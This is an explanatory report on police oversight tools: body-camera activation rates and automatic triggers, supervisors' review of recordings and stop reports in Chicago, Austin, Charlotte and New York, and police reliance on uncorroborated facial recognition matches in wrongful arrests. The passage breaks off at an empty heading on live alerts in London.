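Recording improved most in use-of-force events. This is consistent with the case for an earlier trigger, because an officer who waits may no longer have a free hand to start recording. But the samples taken under the new rule cover less than two months, when the shooting was drawing international attention and officers had an obvious reason to be careful about recording force.

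The amount of footage grew far more than compliance did. In the month after the announcement, officers made 55,729 videos, up from 23,876 the month before, and recorded about 9,060 hours, up from 2,521, according to the Star Tribune's *More Minneapolis Police Officers Using Body Cameras* (2017). The number of videos rose by 133%, while the share of dispatches with a recording rose from 65% to 71%. Second and third officers may have started recording at incidents that already had one video. Officers may also have recorded more of the encounters they began themselves, which a sample of dispatches leaves out.

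Compliance continued to improve after that, but the city had also changed its rules. In April 2018, it required dispatched officers to activate their cameras well before arriving and set penalties ranging from suspension to firing, Police Magazine (2018) reported. By February 2019, officers were starting their cameras about nine times out of ten when required, according to MPR News' *Mpls. police say most officers activate body cameras correctly* (2019). Earlier activation, the threat of discipline and another year and a half of practice could each have contributed.

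### How automatic activation works

Automatic recording began in patrol cars, where switching on the emergency lights could start the dashboard camera. According to Police Magazine, Digital Ally, which makes both dashboard and body-worn cameras, then linked the two so that the car's system also started the officer's body-worn camera.

Newer systems add sensors on the officer. *Law Enforcement Tools to Detect, Document, and Communicate Use of Service Weapons* (Shute and Mecray, 2024), a review for the US National Institute of Justice, describes three parts that these systems share. A sensor detects a physical change, such as a gun leaving its holster. Software then checks whether the change is the target event or something harmless, such as an officer sitting down. If the software finds a match, the device sends a signal, often by Bluetooth, that starts the camera.

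Axon, a large maker of police cameras and Tasers, sells a holster sensor called Signal Sidearm that signals all Axon cameras within 30 feet, according to product details in Police Magazine. If one officer draws a gun, the cameras of nearby colleagues should start recording too. Holster sensors also fit some less-lethal weapons, and car sensors can respond to a siren, an opening door or high speed.

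A camera that is already powered on can recover what happened before the signal, because it keeps a short loop of recent footage, called a buffer, and saves it when recording starts. The department chooses the loop's length and whether it includes sound. Minneapolis set its buffer to 30 seconds without sound in 2017, although the cameras could store two minutes with sound. Phoenix has used 90 seconds without sound since 2021.

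A camera's buffer can save footage from before an officer presses record. MinnPost's *Did a policy aimed at building trust in the Minneapolis Police Department* (2017) pointed out that pressing record soon after the Damond shooting would have preserved the previous 30 seconds. MinnPost expected those seconds to include sound, but the city's auditors found that the department had muted the buffer. The footage could therefore have shown movement in the car, but not what anyone said before Noor fired.

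How much an automatic camera records depends on the event that triggers it. A gun sensor starts the camera late in an encounter, and only in the few encounters where an officer draws a gun. A dispatch trigger, which starts the camera when the officer receives a call, would automate the Phoenix rule and cover ordinary work as well. Police Chief Magazine's *The Need for Policy-Based Automatic Recording in Today's Body-Worn Camera Programs* describes this option, along with cameras that start when an officer runs or enters a marked area. Jason Dombkowski, the former police chief who wrote the article, works for a company that sells these features. He claims that they improve compliance by eliminating human error, but the article gives no before-and-after figures.

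### Where automatic activation fails

Automatic activation still depends on officers keeping the camera powered on. A camera that is off has no buffer to save and may not receive the signal to start recording. Aurora, Colorado, uses sensors on holsters and emergency lights, and its policy tells officers to keep the buffer running while they carry the camera. In the City of Aurora audit, 37 of the 100 videos lacked the required 30-second buffer, and the auditors warned that this could also affect automatic activation. In Minneapolis, the share of videos without a full buffer rose under the new rule because some officers left the camera off until they were ready to record.

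The sensor and its connection can also fail. Axon's holster sensor runs on a coin battery that lasts about 18 months and sends an alert when it is low, so somebody has to act on the alert. The sensor also has to stay paired with the cameras it is meant to start, and developers told Shute and Mecray that reliable Bluetooth connections were a challenge. A product announcement, *The World's First Holster and Camera Auto-Activation System*, promoted a wired link between holster and camera partly because it avoids "Bluetooth connection failures". The seller had an interest in criticizing wireless rivals, but it would have had little reason to advertise this advantage if buyers had never had the problem.

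Automatic triggers can also fail to start a recording when the electronics work. An officer who punches someone or holds them down may never touch a weapon with a sensor. In the Damond case, the patrol car's dashboard camera was not running. The department had set these cameras to start with the police lights, which could not help if nobody switched the lights on. Documents described by Techyes indicate that, more than a year earlier, the city had also arranged to buy 200 Axon units for automatic recording. A sensor on Noor's holster might have triggered a recording of the shooting.

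Cameras can also fall off officers' uniforms. When a Phoenix officer shot Adam Vespoli in March 2022, the officer's camera had reportedly fallen off just before. The officer said he had ordered Vespoli to stop, but no body-worn camera footage exists to confirm or contradict him.

Starting the camera also doesn't ensure a complete recording. Aurora's officers can mute the sound, and did so in 26 of the 100 videos. In 80% of those, they broke the muting rule, for example by giving no reason or never turning the sound back on. Atlanta's department also had automatic activation, which *Audit* describes as tied to firearms and emergency equipment, but some recordings were still badly timed.

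### What makers claim and what outsiders have measured

Axon says that Signal, its family of automatic triggers, "can account for 30% or more of monthly activations". This is a marketing claim about what is possible, and it doesn't mean that agencies record 30% more encounters. An officer might have pressed the button a few seconds later anyway, and one drawn gun can start five cameras, which would count as five activations at a single incident.

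There is little independent evidence on automatic triggers. Shute and Mecray found no publication that reliably documented how often holster sensors start recordings. They summarized manufacturers' descriptions without testing the products and called for more independent evaluation. The Aurora audit comes from outside the industry, but the auditors measured officers' compliance rather than the triggers. They found that 11% of videos did not comply with the activation rule. They did not report how many of the 100 recordings had started automatically, or how often a sensor failed to start one when it should have.

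Testers could check directly whether the equipment works by drawing weapons and switching on lights many times, with cameras at different distances, and counting how many cameras start recording. Finding out whether it changes policing requires comparing departments that have it with departments that don't.

### The Princeton thesis on holster sensors

*Hands Off* (Moreno, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, made that comparison for Signal Sidearm. It found that departments with automatic activation uploaded 52% to 95% more videos per encounter and used force 36% to 44% less often. Conventional cameras had no significant effect on force. Arrest rates did not change, which Moreno takes as a sign that officers showed restraint rather than withdrawing from enforcement.

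Moreno used a staggered difference-in-differences design. The basic method compares the change in a department that adopts the sensors with the change over the same period in one that doesn't:

effect = (adopter after − adopter before) − (non-adopter after − non-adopter before)

In an invented example, force falls from 10 to 6 incidents per 1,000 encounters in the adopting department and from 10 to 9 in the other. The estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, or 3 fewer incidents per 1,000 encounters. The adopting department would otherwise have had 9, so the reduction is one third. "Staggered" means that departments adopt at different times, which gives the researcher many such comparisons and makes it less likely that one unusual year explains the result.

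Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes permanent differences between departments, such as one city being more violent than another, and any trend that affects all departments equally. The remaining difference is the effect of the sensors only if police use of force would have followed the same trend in both groups without them.

The rise in video counts is hard to attribute to a holster sensor alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose a department makes 60 videos per 100 encounters before it buys the sensors. An increase of 52% would add 31 videos, and an increase of 95% would add 57. If officers draw a gun in one of every 100 encounters, and each draw starts four cameras that would otherwise have stayed off, the sensors add four videos. Officers would have to draw guns in about eight of every 100 encounters to produce even the 52% increase.

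Other triggers could account for the difference. Axon sells vehicle triggers as well as holster sensors under the Signal name, and officers turn on emergency lights far more often than they draw guns. Aurora's department uses both, and it began using its current camera system only in 2021. If many departments in the thesis bought holster sensors as part of a similar package, the results measure the effect of the whole package, including better cameras, new training and new software for supervisors.

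Officers may also have changed their habits. If they know that a camera will start by itself in a serious incident, they have less to gain by leaving it off and may press the button earlier. This would be a real effect of the sensor and would support Moreno's argument that officers respond to credible monitoring. But officers can make more videos per encounter without recording many more encounters. In Minneapolis, the number of videos more than doubled while the share of dispatches with a recording rose by six percentage points.

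Departments also chose whether and when to buy the holster sensors. A city might buy them after a scandal, while a new chief is tightening the rules on force. Force would then fall for other reasons, and the method would attribute the drop to the sensors. A department that buys them after an unusually violent year might see force fall back to its normal level anyway.

The reduction in force is large for a device that reacts only to a drawn gun, since police use their hands far more often than their firearms. It is close to the 37% reduction at the sites that followed the recording protocol in the ten-trial study. The thesis differs on arrests from the Phoenix trial, where Huff and colleagues found that an arrest was more likely when officers activated their cameras. But the Phoenix officers chose when to record, so that result may not apply to cameras that start automatically.

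Records of what started each video (button, holster or emergency lights) would help to distinguish between these explanations. Axon's 30% claim implies that the company can count automatic activations separately. If the lights started most of the additional videos, the holster sensor would explain little of the increase. If officers started most of them by pressing the button, then the sensors, or the changes that accompanied them, had altered officers' own behaviour.

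## Do supervisors review the recordings?

In the departments that auditors have examined, the share of required reviews that supervisors completed ranges from nearly all to almost none. Supervisors find few problems in the reviews they complete. In New York, a court-appointed monitor judges the same police stops as the supervisors, who miss most of the stops that the monitor finds unlawful.

In a routine review, a supervisor selects a recording, checks it against policy, logs the result and corrects the officer if something is wrong. No complaint is needed, so a review can catch bad habits before they do harm. The workload varies widely. Austin, Texas, told supervisors to inspect their officers' videos every quarter. Supervisors in Charlotte, North Carolina, watch videos from every officer every month. Chicago asks supervisors to review one video per shift, however many officers worked it.

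### One recording per watch in Chicago

Until June 2017, Chicago's camera order told lieutenants to "randomly review" recordings but did not say how often. The new version required the lieutenant running each shift to review one randomly selected recording per tour of duty. The lieutenant had to check that the officer had followed policy, consider whether anyone needed training, and confirm that the recording had a dispatch number. The results went through the district's executive officer and commander to the department's Inspections Division, which reported each quarter to a committee of senior officials.

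The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Chicago Police Department's Random Reviews of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2019) covers November 2017 to March 2018 in the first seven districts to receive cameras. Each district had to complete one review for each of its three daily watches, or 84 to 93 reviews a month. Only three of the seven reported how many they had completed.

| District | Nov. | Dec. | Jan. | Feb. | March |
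|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 90 | 93 | 93 | 84 | 93 |
| Shakespeare (14th) | 69 | 75 | 81 | 78 | 82 |
| 15th | no count | no count | no count | 83 | 92 |
| Deering (9th) | no count | no count | no count | 51 | 36 |

Lieutenants in the Shakespeare district logged 385 of 453 required reviews over the five months, or 85%. Those in the Deering district logged 39% in March. Four districts gave no numbers, but three of them reported or implied full compliance in some months. The inspector general's staff did not verify the counts, so a shortfall could mean that lieutenants didn't do the reviews or that they did them without logging them.

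The department judged compliance inconsistently. It found three of its 22 districts compliant in March 2018: Shakespeare, with 82 reviews, and two others, with 88 and 80. The Inspections Division used a standard of 84 reviews, which is correct for 28 days but too low for March, and two of the three districts fell short even of that. The 15th District logged 92 reviews but was not among the three. A monthly total was also a poor measure because lieutenants could skip reviews for several shifts and catch up by watching several videos in one shift.

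Lieutenants faced no discipline for missed reviews. A member of the oversight committee said in June 2018 that the camera program was still in its early stages and the department did not yet want to punish anyone formally. By then, the seven districts had been using cameras for almost two years. The order required the committee to meet quarterly, but it did not meet in the second half of 2017. At its meeting on June 20, 2018, the head of the Inspections Division summarized a report from February, though the division had finished a newer one two days before the meeting.

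### How lieutenants chose what to watch

Chicago's order did not define random selection, and the department gave lieutenants no training in it. Lieutenants in the 14th and 15th Districts told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that they chose an officer whose videos they had not reviewed recently, then looked through that officer's latest recordings and picked one. When they were busy, they tended to pick a shorter one. One lieutenant said that expectations about an officer's conduct could also affect the choice, because a review takes less time when the officer generally follows policy.

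Choosing the officer first is defensible because it spreads the reviews across the district, but picking the video by hand is a problem. In a hypothetical district with 1,000 recordings, 200 are long and 800 are short. Thirty of the long ones and 20 of the short ones contain a breach of policy, so the true rate is 5%. Lieutenants who watch only short recordings will find breaches in about 2.5% of them, half the true rate. They could complete every required review and never see the breaches in the long recordings, which are more likely to show complicated incidents.

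Favoring trusted officers' videos has a similar effect, and it also leaves the lieutenant's opinion of those officers untested. A clean video adds very little information if the lieutenant picked it because they expected it to be clean.

Even perfect compliance would have provided little oversight. One video per watch in 22 districts comes to about 24,000 a year, or about three for each of the more than 7,000 Chicago officers who had cameras at the end of 2017. In a coalition letter, the ACLU of Illinois (2022) called the one-video rule inadequate.

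### Chicago's search for software

The police department's main response to the 2019 findings was a plan to use software called Axon Performance to pick the videos, remind lieutenants to watch them, log the results and keep an audit trail. The department said this would address five of the inspector general's eight recommendations, but gave no date.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up* (2021) reports that the department tried the software in one district, where an algorithm chose a video for the lieutenant each shift. The department worked out that the full system would cost too much only after it had bought and set up the pilot. It then hired another company to build an alternative. Meanwhile, a training bulletin repeated the rule about random selection without explaining how to do it. In April 2021, the team monitoring Chicago's court-supervised police reforms worried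 that the reviews had "reached a standstill".

The department still cited these reviews as evidence of oversight. When COPA (2021), the city's civilian police accountability office, recommended regular audits of how officers used their cameras, the department replied that random video reviews were one of its two main ways of judging whether camera training worked. But unless the videos were selected properly, the reviews could give a misleading picture of camera use across the department.

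The April 2018 version of the order remained in place until late 2023, when the department released a new policy. The Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 9* (2024) reports that camera problems such as late activation were still the most common reason for a debriefing in a department unit's 2023 reviews of officers' tactics.

Under the Chicago Police Department's current order, in force since June 30, 2026, the lieutenant enters the date, watch and unit into an application, which now picks one recording at random. The lieutenant marks it as reviewed and completes a report. If the application fails, the lieutenant must contact the help desk and write down the ticket number. The order also explicitly requires visiting lieutenants to do the review, closing a gap that the 15th District had used to explain its missing reviews. The department's Audit Division must regularly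 audit the reviews.

The new procedure should end the preference for reviewing short videos and videos from trusted officers. But it can't ensure that the lieutenant pays attention, and it can't reveal encounters that nobody recorded.

### "Redundant" inspections in Austin

The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *Austin Police Department Body-Worn Cameras* (2019) reports that Austin's supervisors had stopped doing quarterly inspections altogether. The auditors checked the viewing logs of 151 videos recorded between August 2018 and January 2019. A supervisor had watched one of them, on the day of the incident. The auditors found no sign that anyone had watched any of the videos for a quarterly inspection.

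That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Assistant Chief Joseph Chacon told a city committee that officers had made about 750,000 videos in those six months, the Austin Monitor reported, and the department had about 1,900 cameras. If supervisors had to watch one video per camera each quarter, full compliance would have meant watching 3,800 videos in six months, or about 0.5% of the total. A random sample of 151 would then have included none of those videos nearly half the time.

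Better evidence comes from patrol supervisors, who had written to the department's leaders that inspecting both body-worn and dashboard camera videos was "redundant" and had never identified wrongdoing by an officer. They also did not know whether commanders ever evaluated the results. Chacon did not dispute the gap. He said the department had been combining its inspections of cameras, vehicles and sidearms into one process, and that supervisors took this as a signal to hold off on inspections.

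The supervisors said they never found wrongdoing, and they may have been right. The auditors watched the 151 videos and concluded that officers generally followed the camera policy, but they also found faults that a supervisor could have corrected. Eighteen videos appeared to be in the wrong category, and six stopped before the incident was over. One officer stopped recording for a "personal conversation" with a colleague and never started again. In five videos, a jacket or safety vest covered the camera for long stretches. The department responded by buying vests that zip up to just below the camera and giving officers a second mount for their jackets.

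Supervisors who look only for misconduct will find reviewing recordings pointless, and those who hear nothing back from commanders have little reason to continue. The Austin Office of the City Auditor later reported that the city had begun having supervisors review the videos. In Durham, North Carolina, auditors could not confirm whether supervisors were doing random reviews, according to Chapelboro's *Durham audit finds police body camera compliance problems*.

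### 2,216 videos without a concern in Charlotte

Supervisors in Charlotte did watch the videos, but 24 of them watched 2,216 without noting a concern, according to a city audit reported by WCNC Charlotte. Reviewers generally noted concerns about 3% of the time. The auditors thought it unlikely that so many videos contained nothing worth noting, and said the police department did not analyze how well its supervisors reviewed videos.

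If each video independently had a 3% chance of raising a concern, the 24 supervisors should have noted about 66. The chance of none at all would be:

0.97²²¹⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³⁰

This is effectively zero, but the calculation is unfair to the supervisors. The auditors singled out these 24 because they had noted nothing. With an average of about 92 videos each, the chance that any one supervisor would find nothing is:

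0.97⁹² ≈ 0.06

About one supervisor in 16 would therefore have a blank record by chance. If 400 supervisors had each reviewed that many videos, 24 blank records would be close to the number expected by chance, but with only 100 supervisors the expected number would be about six.

The videos are also unlikely to be independent, so a concern in one video probably makes a concern in the supervisor's next video more or less likely. A supervisor may review the same officers month after month, and careful officers on a quiet shift will produce one clean video after another. Each supervisor also judges every video by their own idea of what counts as a concern.

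Such differences make blank records more common. Suppose that half of the supervisors note concerns in 1% of videos and the other half in 5%. The average is still 3%, but the chance of a blank record after 92 videos is about 40% in the first group and 1% in the second. About 20% of all supervisors would therefore have a blank record, compared with 6% if they all noted concerns in 3% of videos.

The totals would look the same whether supervisors in the 1% group oversee better officers or are just more lenient. A second person would have to watch some of the same videos to tell which is true, but Charlotte's auditors were unable to watch any.

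The police department had grounds for defending its reviews. Supervisors and internal auditors had raised nearly 2,500 concerns in recent years, according to WCNC Charlotte's *CMPD bodycam audits flag hundreds of 'concerns'*, and officers' behavior appeared to be improving, based on department data. Captain Michael Harris, whose division helped develop the reviews, said that officers usually don't repeat a mistake after counseling. That is plausible for simple habits such as pressing a button late. But the number of concerns could also fall because reviewers became less strict. The department promised closer oversight of supervisors after the audit.

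Low rates of concern also mean that supervisors spend a long time finding each one. At 3%, a supervisor has to watch about 33 videos to find one concern. If each video takes ten minutes, that is more than five hours, often for something as minor as a wrong label. Chicago's lieutenants must fit reviews around other duties, including deciding whether there was probable cause for each arrest. Understandably, busy supervisors put those decisions first.

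Review may still be worthwhile if it deters misconduct, since officers who know that someone may watch their videos have a reason to behave well. Deterrence would also lower the rate of concern, so a low rate could be a sign that review is working. But deterrence depends on officers believing that the reviewer would notice a problem and act on it.

### New York's stop reports

New York offers a more direct test of whether supervisors notice problems, because a court-appointed monitor's team judges some of the same stops. In 2013, a federal court required the police department to make its street stops constitutional and appointed the independent monitor. Officers must complete a report each time they stop someone on suspicion of a crime, and a supervisor reviews whether the stop and any frisk (a pat-down for weapons) or search were lawful. The monitor's team then assesses a sample itself.

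*Monitor's Thirty-Second Report* (Denerstein, 2026) gives the results for the last three months of 2025. The table shows the share that each group of reviewers found unlawful.

| Reviewer | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Commands' own inspections | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| NYPD Quality Assurance Section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Court monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |

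These figures imply that supervisors caught at most two of every nine stops that the monitor found unlawful, even if the monitor agreed with them about every stop they rejected. For frisks and searches, they caught at most about a third. Their reviews were even weaker in the first half of 2025. *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (Denerstein, 2026) reports that supervisors found 1% of stops unlawful in that period, while the monitor found 11% of the same stops unlawful. The NYPD Monitor (2026) reported the same pattern for the third quarter.

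Supervisors approved nearly everything even in units with poor records, so good conduct can't explain these approval rates. In early 2025, the monitor found that only 75% of stops by Neighborhood Safety Teams and 64% of those by Public Safety Teams were lawful. Officers in these specialized units start most of their stops on their own initiative rather than in response to a call. Their supervisors found only 1% of stops, frisks and searches unlawful. If supervisors were judging each stop on its merits, they should have rejected far more in these units than elsewhere.

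Whether a stop was lawful is a matter of judgment, so the monitor could be too strict. The department's own Quality Assurance Section also finds far more unlawful stops than the supervisors do, which gives the monitor's view some support. But the section is not fully independent of the monitor. It used to be much more lenient, and its findings moved closer to the monitor's after the monitor's team worked with it on its audits.

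In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of the stops that the monitor considered lawful ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of those it considered unlawful. The monitor's judgments seem to reflect how strong the officers' grounds were. But an arrest could also make an assessor more willing to see the stop as justified, which would exaggerate the difference.

Workload is a weaker excuse in New York than in Chicago. The department told the Queens Daily Eagle that reported stops had fallen from more than 680,000 in 2011 to fewer than 30,000 in 2025 (*NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*), which leaves supervisors with far fewer reports to read. The 2025 figure averages less than one reported stop per day for each of the 132 commands that the Quality Assurance Section audits. The NYPD Monitor estimates that officers failed to report 18% of stops in 2025, and those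 stops never reach a supervisor.

A more likely explanation is that supervisors are reluctant to find fault with officers they work with every day. Senior officers in the same commands reject more stops, which fits this explanation. The department also has an early intervention program to correct officers with repeated problems, and the monitor found that some commanders in it too often excused such an officer as an "active cop", which fits too.

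### Correcting the officer

Finding a violation does little good if nobody acts on it. In the first half of 2025, New York's Quality Assurance Section sent commands 305 cases in which it had judged a stop unlawful. Denerstein lists the responses:

| Command's response | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the officer instructions | 150 | 49% |
| Took no action | 97 | 32% |
| Rejected the finding | 29 | 10% |
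| Made an entry in a performance feedback system | 21 | 7% |
| Imposed command discipline | 8 | 3% |

Instructions may be the right response to an officer's first mistake about a difficult area of law, but they are harder to defend when the officer keeps making the same mistake. The NYPD Monitor's *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (2025) had already found "minimal to no discipline" in commands' responses to the 2024 audits. WTTW News' *After 6 Years, CPD Now in Compliance With 16% of Consent Decree* reports that an ACLU lawyer, citing police data, said Chicago supervisors corrected officers in only 3% of cases in which the department had flagged a policy violation.

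Commands in southern Brooklyn did better for a while. In December 2024, police headquarters called in their commanders to explain why officers were not completing stop reports. The commands responded mostly with instruction and retraining, and a second meeting in January 2025 revealed similar failures. The department had removed one sergeant from a specialized team partly over unreported stops, but the sergeant was still working with that team and had failed to report another stop.

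By the third meeting, in March, commands had disciplined or reassigned officers with repeated failures and disbanded one team. Headquarters then reviewed camera footage and found only two encounters (1%) in which officers had not completed a required form. But in January 2026, headquarters called the commanders back for a fourth meeting because commands had again stopped disciplining officers who repeatedly broke the rules.

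## Do investigators check facial recognition matches?

Police policies usually treat a facial recognition match as a lead, which an investigator must back up with other evidence before arresting anyone. Many departments have made arrests without that evidence. Some investigators have checked a match only by looking at the two faces again, or by asking a witness to look. This is a weak test because the software selects people who look like the person in the image.

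### From photo to arrest

Police often start with a still from a security camera, which the software may compare with mug shots, driver's license photos or pictures collected from the internet. An analyst picks a face from the software's list of candidates and sends it to a detective as a lead. Before making an arrest, the detective should find evidence that does not depend on the face, such as phone location records or fingerprints.

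Detroit police reviewed a facial recognition match in several steps but still arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, for stealing five watches from a boutique in 2018. The search returned 243 photos, with an old license photo of Williams ranked ninth, according to The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests. So Detroit Is Making Changes* (2024). The analyst judged him the best match. A detective then showed a six-photo lineup that included Williams to the security contractor who had supplied the store's video, and she chose him too. The police obtained a warrant, and Williams spent 30 hours in jail in January 2020. Checking his whereabouts could have ruled him out, because he was at his desk at an automotive supply company during the theft.

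Warnings against relying on a match alone are standard. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more" (Wessler, 2024, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*). Detroit's policy of September 2019 put the warning partly in capital letters and required "further investigation", but did not specify what that should involve. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after again relying on a false match followed by a photo lineup.

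### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) investigated how widely police ignore the requirement to corroborate facial recognition matches. It identified 75 departments that use the technology, 40 of which shared records of arrests it had led to. Seventeen of those gave too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this violated the department's own policy.

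The 65% figure is a share of departments, not arrests, so a department that corroborated 99 matches out of 100 would count the same as one that never corroborated any. Some of these arrests may also have been correct. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests without independent corroboration, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft.

The 23 departments were those that kept and released detailed records, so they were not a random sample either. If officers in the 17 unclear departments had always corroborated their matches, the share of departments with at least one uncorroborated arrest would fall to 15 of 40, or 38%. If each of the 17 had made at least one such arrest, the share would rise to 32 of 40, or 80%. That range excludes departments that shared nothing. Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software, has told potential investors that 3,100 American police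 departments use its product.

The records also covered only searches that ended in an arrest. They left out cases in which a detective checked a match, found that the person was elsewhere and dropped the lead. The investigation therefore can't show how often officers check matches or how many errors they catch. It does show that uncorroborated arrests happen in many departments, including ones with written rules against them. Some officers clearly trusted the software. In one police report, an officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

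The same caution applies to lists of wrongful arrests. The Post counted eight in the United States by January 2025. In April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents some of those arrested, put the number at more than a dozen. It said that in most of the known cases, police had been warned that a match is only a lead. These cases show that the warning can fail, but not how often, because the lists leave out cases where officers heeded the warning and avoided a wrongful arrest.

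### What the police could have checked

In several of these cases, police already had the evidence that would have cleared the suspect or could easily have found it. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to another potential suspect, according to documents from Parks's later lawsuit. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the officers had contrary evidence and still relied on the match. They also had some human confirmation, since an officer who had seen the suspect looked at the search result and said it matched his memory.

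Jason Vernau's case was different because the software correctly identified him in a bank's video. Miami police accused him of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check, but he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 check at the same branch on the same day, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Even a perfect comparison of faces would have matched him to the video. The time stamp on the transaction would have revealed the mistake, but his lawyer told The Washington Post that police never checked it.

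In St. Louis, police did try to corroborate a match, but the way they did it increased the risk of a misidentification. They had searched with an image from blurry video of an assault on a security guard, which showed a man in a hood and surgical mask. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. Eight months after the attack, detectives showed a photo lineup to the guard, Michael Feldman, who had a brain injury and had told them he remembered almost nothing. Feldman first put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and accepted his answer when he switched to Gatlin.

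An officer's body camera recorded all of this, and a police report mentioned the recording. The prosecutor's office said it learned of the video only when an officer brought it up at a deposition, months after the arrest. A judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately ruled out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

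Gatlin's case also gives reason to doubt that a later check will catch what the detective missed. In the complaint, police wrote only that he "has been identified". A judge could not tell from those words that the identification relied on a computer search on a half-covered face. When the Post published its findings, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition.

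ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against a Florence detective over the 2024 arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also ruled that, at this stage, the detective did not have qualified immunity, which can protect officials from lawsuits. Osorio still has to prove his allegations. Other suits are pending, including one by a Florida man against several agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

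### When someone else runs the search

Police rules on facial recognition generally cover searches by police staff. Two cases show what happens when the match comes from outside.

In December 2019, someone impersonated a customer at a SunTrust bank branch in Montgomery County, Maryland, and withdrew money from her account. The bank's investigator circulated an alert, and an unknown person ran a facial recognition search that suggested Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, as a possible match. The investigator told police that a comparison with Williams's arrest photos had "resulted in the identification". One detective was doubtful and wrote to colleagues that the case needed "a separate verification". None seems to have followed, according to a letter to the county's police chief from the ACLU (2026), which represents Williams.

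Another Montgomery County detective compared the bank's images with Williams's arrest photos and decided that they showed the same woman. In his application for charges, he told the court that the bank had "developed" her as a suspect, but did not mention the facial recognition software. The impostor had also struck in Anne Arundel County, elsewhere in Maryland. A detective there copied the bank's claim that the impostor "was recognized" as Williams and made her own side-by-side comparison, according to the ACLU's (2026) letter to the county's police chief. The bank and two police forces had identified Williams, but all of their identifications began with the same search.

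Williams spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors in three counties dropped the charges. She had never been to Maryland before her arrest. Her Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma during the December withdrawals, and the records detectives already had showed no link to Maryland.

Neither police department had a facial recognition policy at the time, so the detectives were not breaking one. Both now have policies, and a 2024 state law restricts how police use matches. But Montgomery County's policy does not mention searches by outsiders, as the ACLU points out, so a detective could still receive a lead from a bank without knowing which photo, database or software produced it.

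The NYPD lets its staff compare probe images only with arrest and parole photos. A detective trying to identify a protester accused of throwing a rock got around this rule by turning to a New York City fire marshal who had access to Clearview. The marshal's search led to pictures of Zuhdi Ahmed, a student, at his high school formal, in a school play and at his graduation. A judge later found that these steps "clearly contravene official NYPD policy" and dismissed the case, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*.

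The complaint in New York was about the method, so the judge did not need to find that the software had picked the wrong man. Emails between the detective and the marshal revealed the breach. An audit of the NYPD's own searches would probably have missed it, because the police had not run this search.

### Why a second look adds little

A detective who compares the probe image with the candidate's photo repeats the comparison the software has just made. The software searched thousands or millions of faces for the ones most like the probe. If the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate will be an innocent person who strongly resembles the person in the probe image, and the detective will see that resemblance too.

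In an invented example, police run 100 facial recognition searches. The top match is the culprit in 70 of them. In the other 30, the culprit isn't in the database, so the top match is a look-alike. A human checker approves all 70 culprits but also half of the look-alikes. Of the resulting 85 leads, 15 (18%) point to innocent people.

Police may then add another check. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

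| Checks on the 100 top candidates | Culprits passed | Innocent people passed | Innocent share of leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| One visual check | 70 | 15 | 18% |
| A second visual check that makes the same mistakes | 70 | 15 | 18% |
| A second check that passes half of the remaining innocent people at random | 70 | 7.5 | 10% |
| A visual check, then location evidence that clears nine in ten innocent people | 70 | 1.5 | 2% |

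In the third row, the file looks stronger because two people have confirmed each match, but the risk to innocent people hasn't changed. Real visual checks probably fall between the third and fourth rows, because two people won't agree about every pair of faces but will tend to mistake the same close resemblances for matches.

A witness can also repeat the software's error. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told the Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people could not tell them apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said. The other photos in a lineup, called fillers, are not selected from a huge database for their likeness to the culprit, so the look-alike will tend to stand out, even to a witness with a good memory. In Woodruff's lawsuit, a federal court also said that a witness is likely to select a false match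 in a photo lineup.

The order of the list can also mislead people. In a 2012 study that the Post cites, fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly match prints that appeared at the top of a computer's list. Reviewers don't always defer to the ranking, since Detroit's analyst chose Robert Williams, who was ninth on the list. But searching further down the list also gives them more look-alikes to choose from.

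The share of wrong leads also depends on how often the culprit is missing from the database. Suppose that happens in 60 of the 100 searches rather than 30. The same checker, still passing half of the look-alikes, would produce 70 leads, 30 of which (43%) would point to innocent people. Gatlin's lawyer, Brooke Lima, objected to the St. Louis system on these grounds. It searched only the mug shots of people arrested in the area, so it might have returned candidates even if the attacker had never been arrested there.

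A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also supplies closer look-alikes when the culprit is missing. If these are so similar that the checker passes 27 of the original 30, the innocent share of leads rises from 18% to 28%. Software that is better at finding similar faces could therefore make the human check less useful when the culprit is missing, which is when the check matters.

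### Live alerts in London

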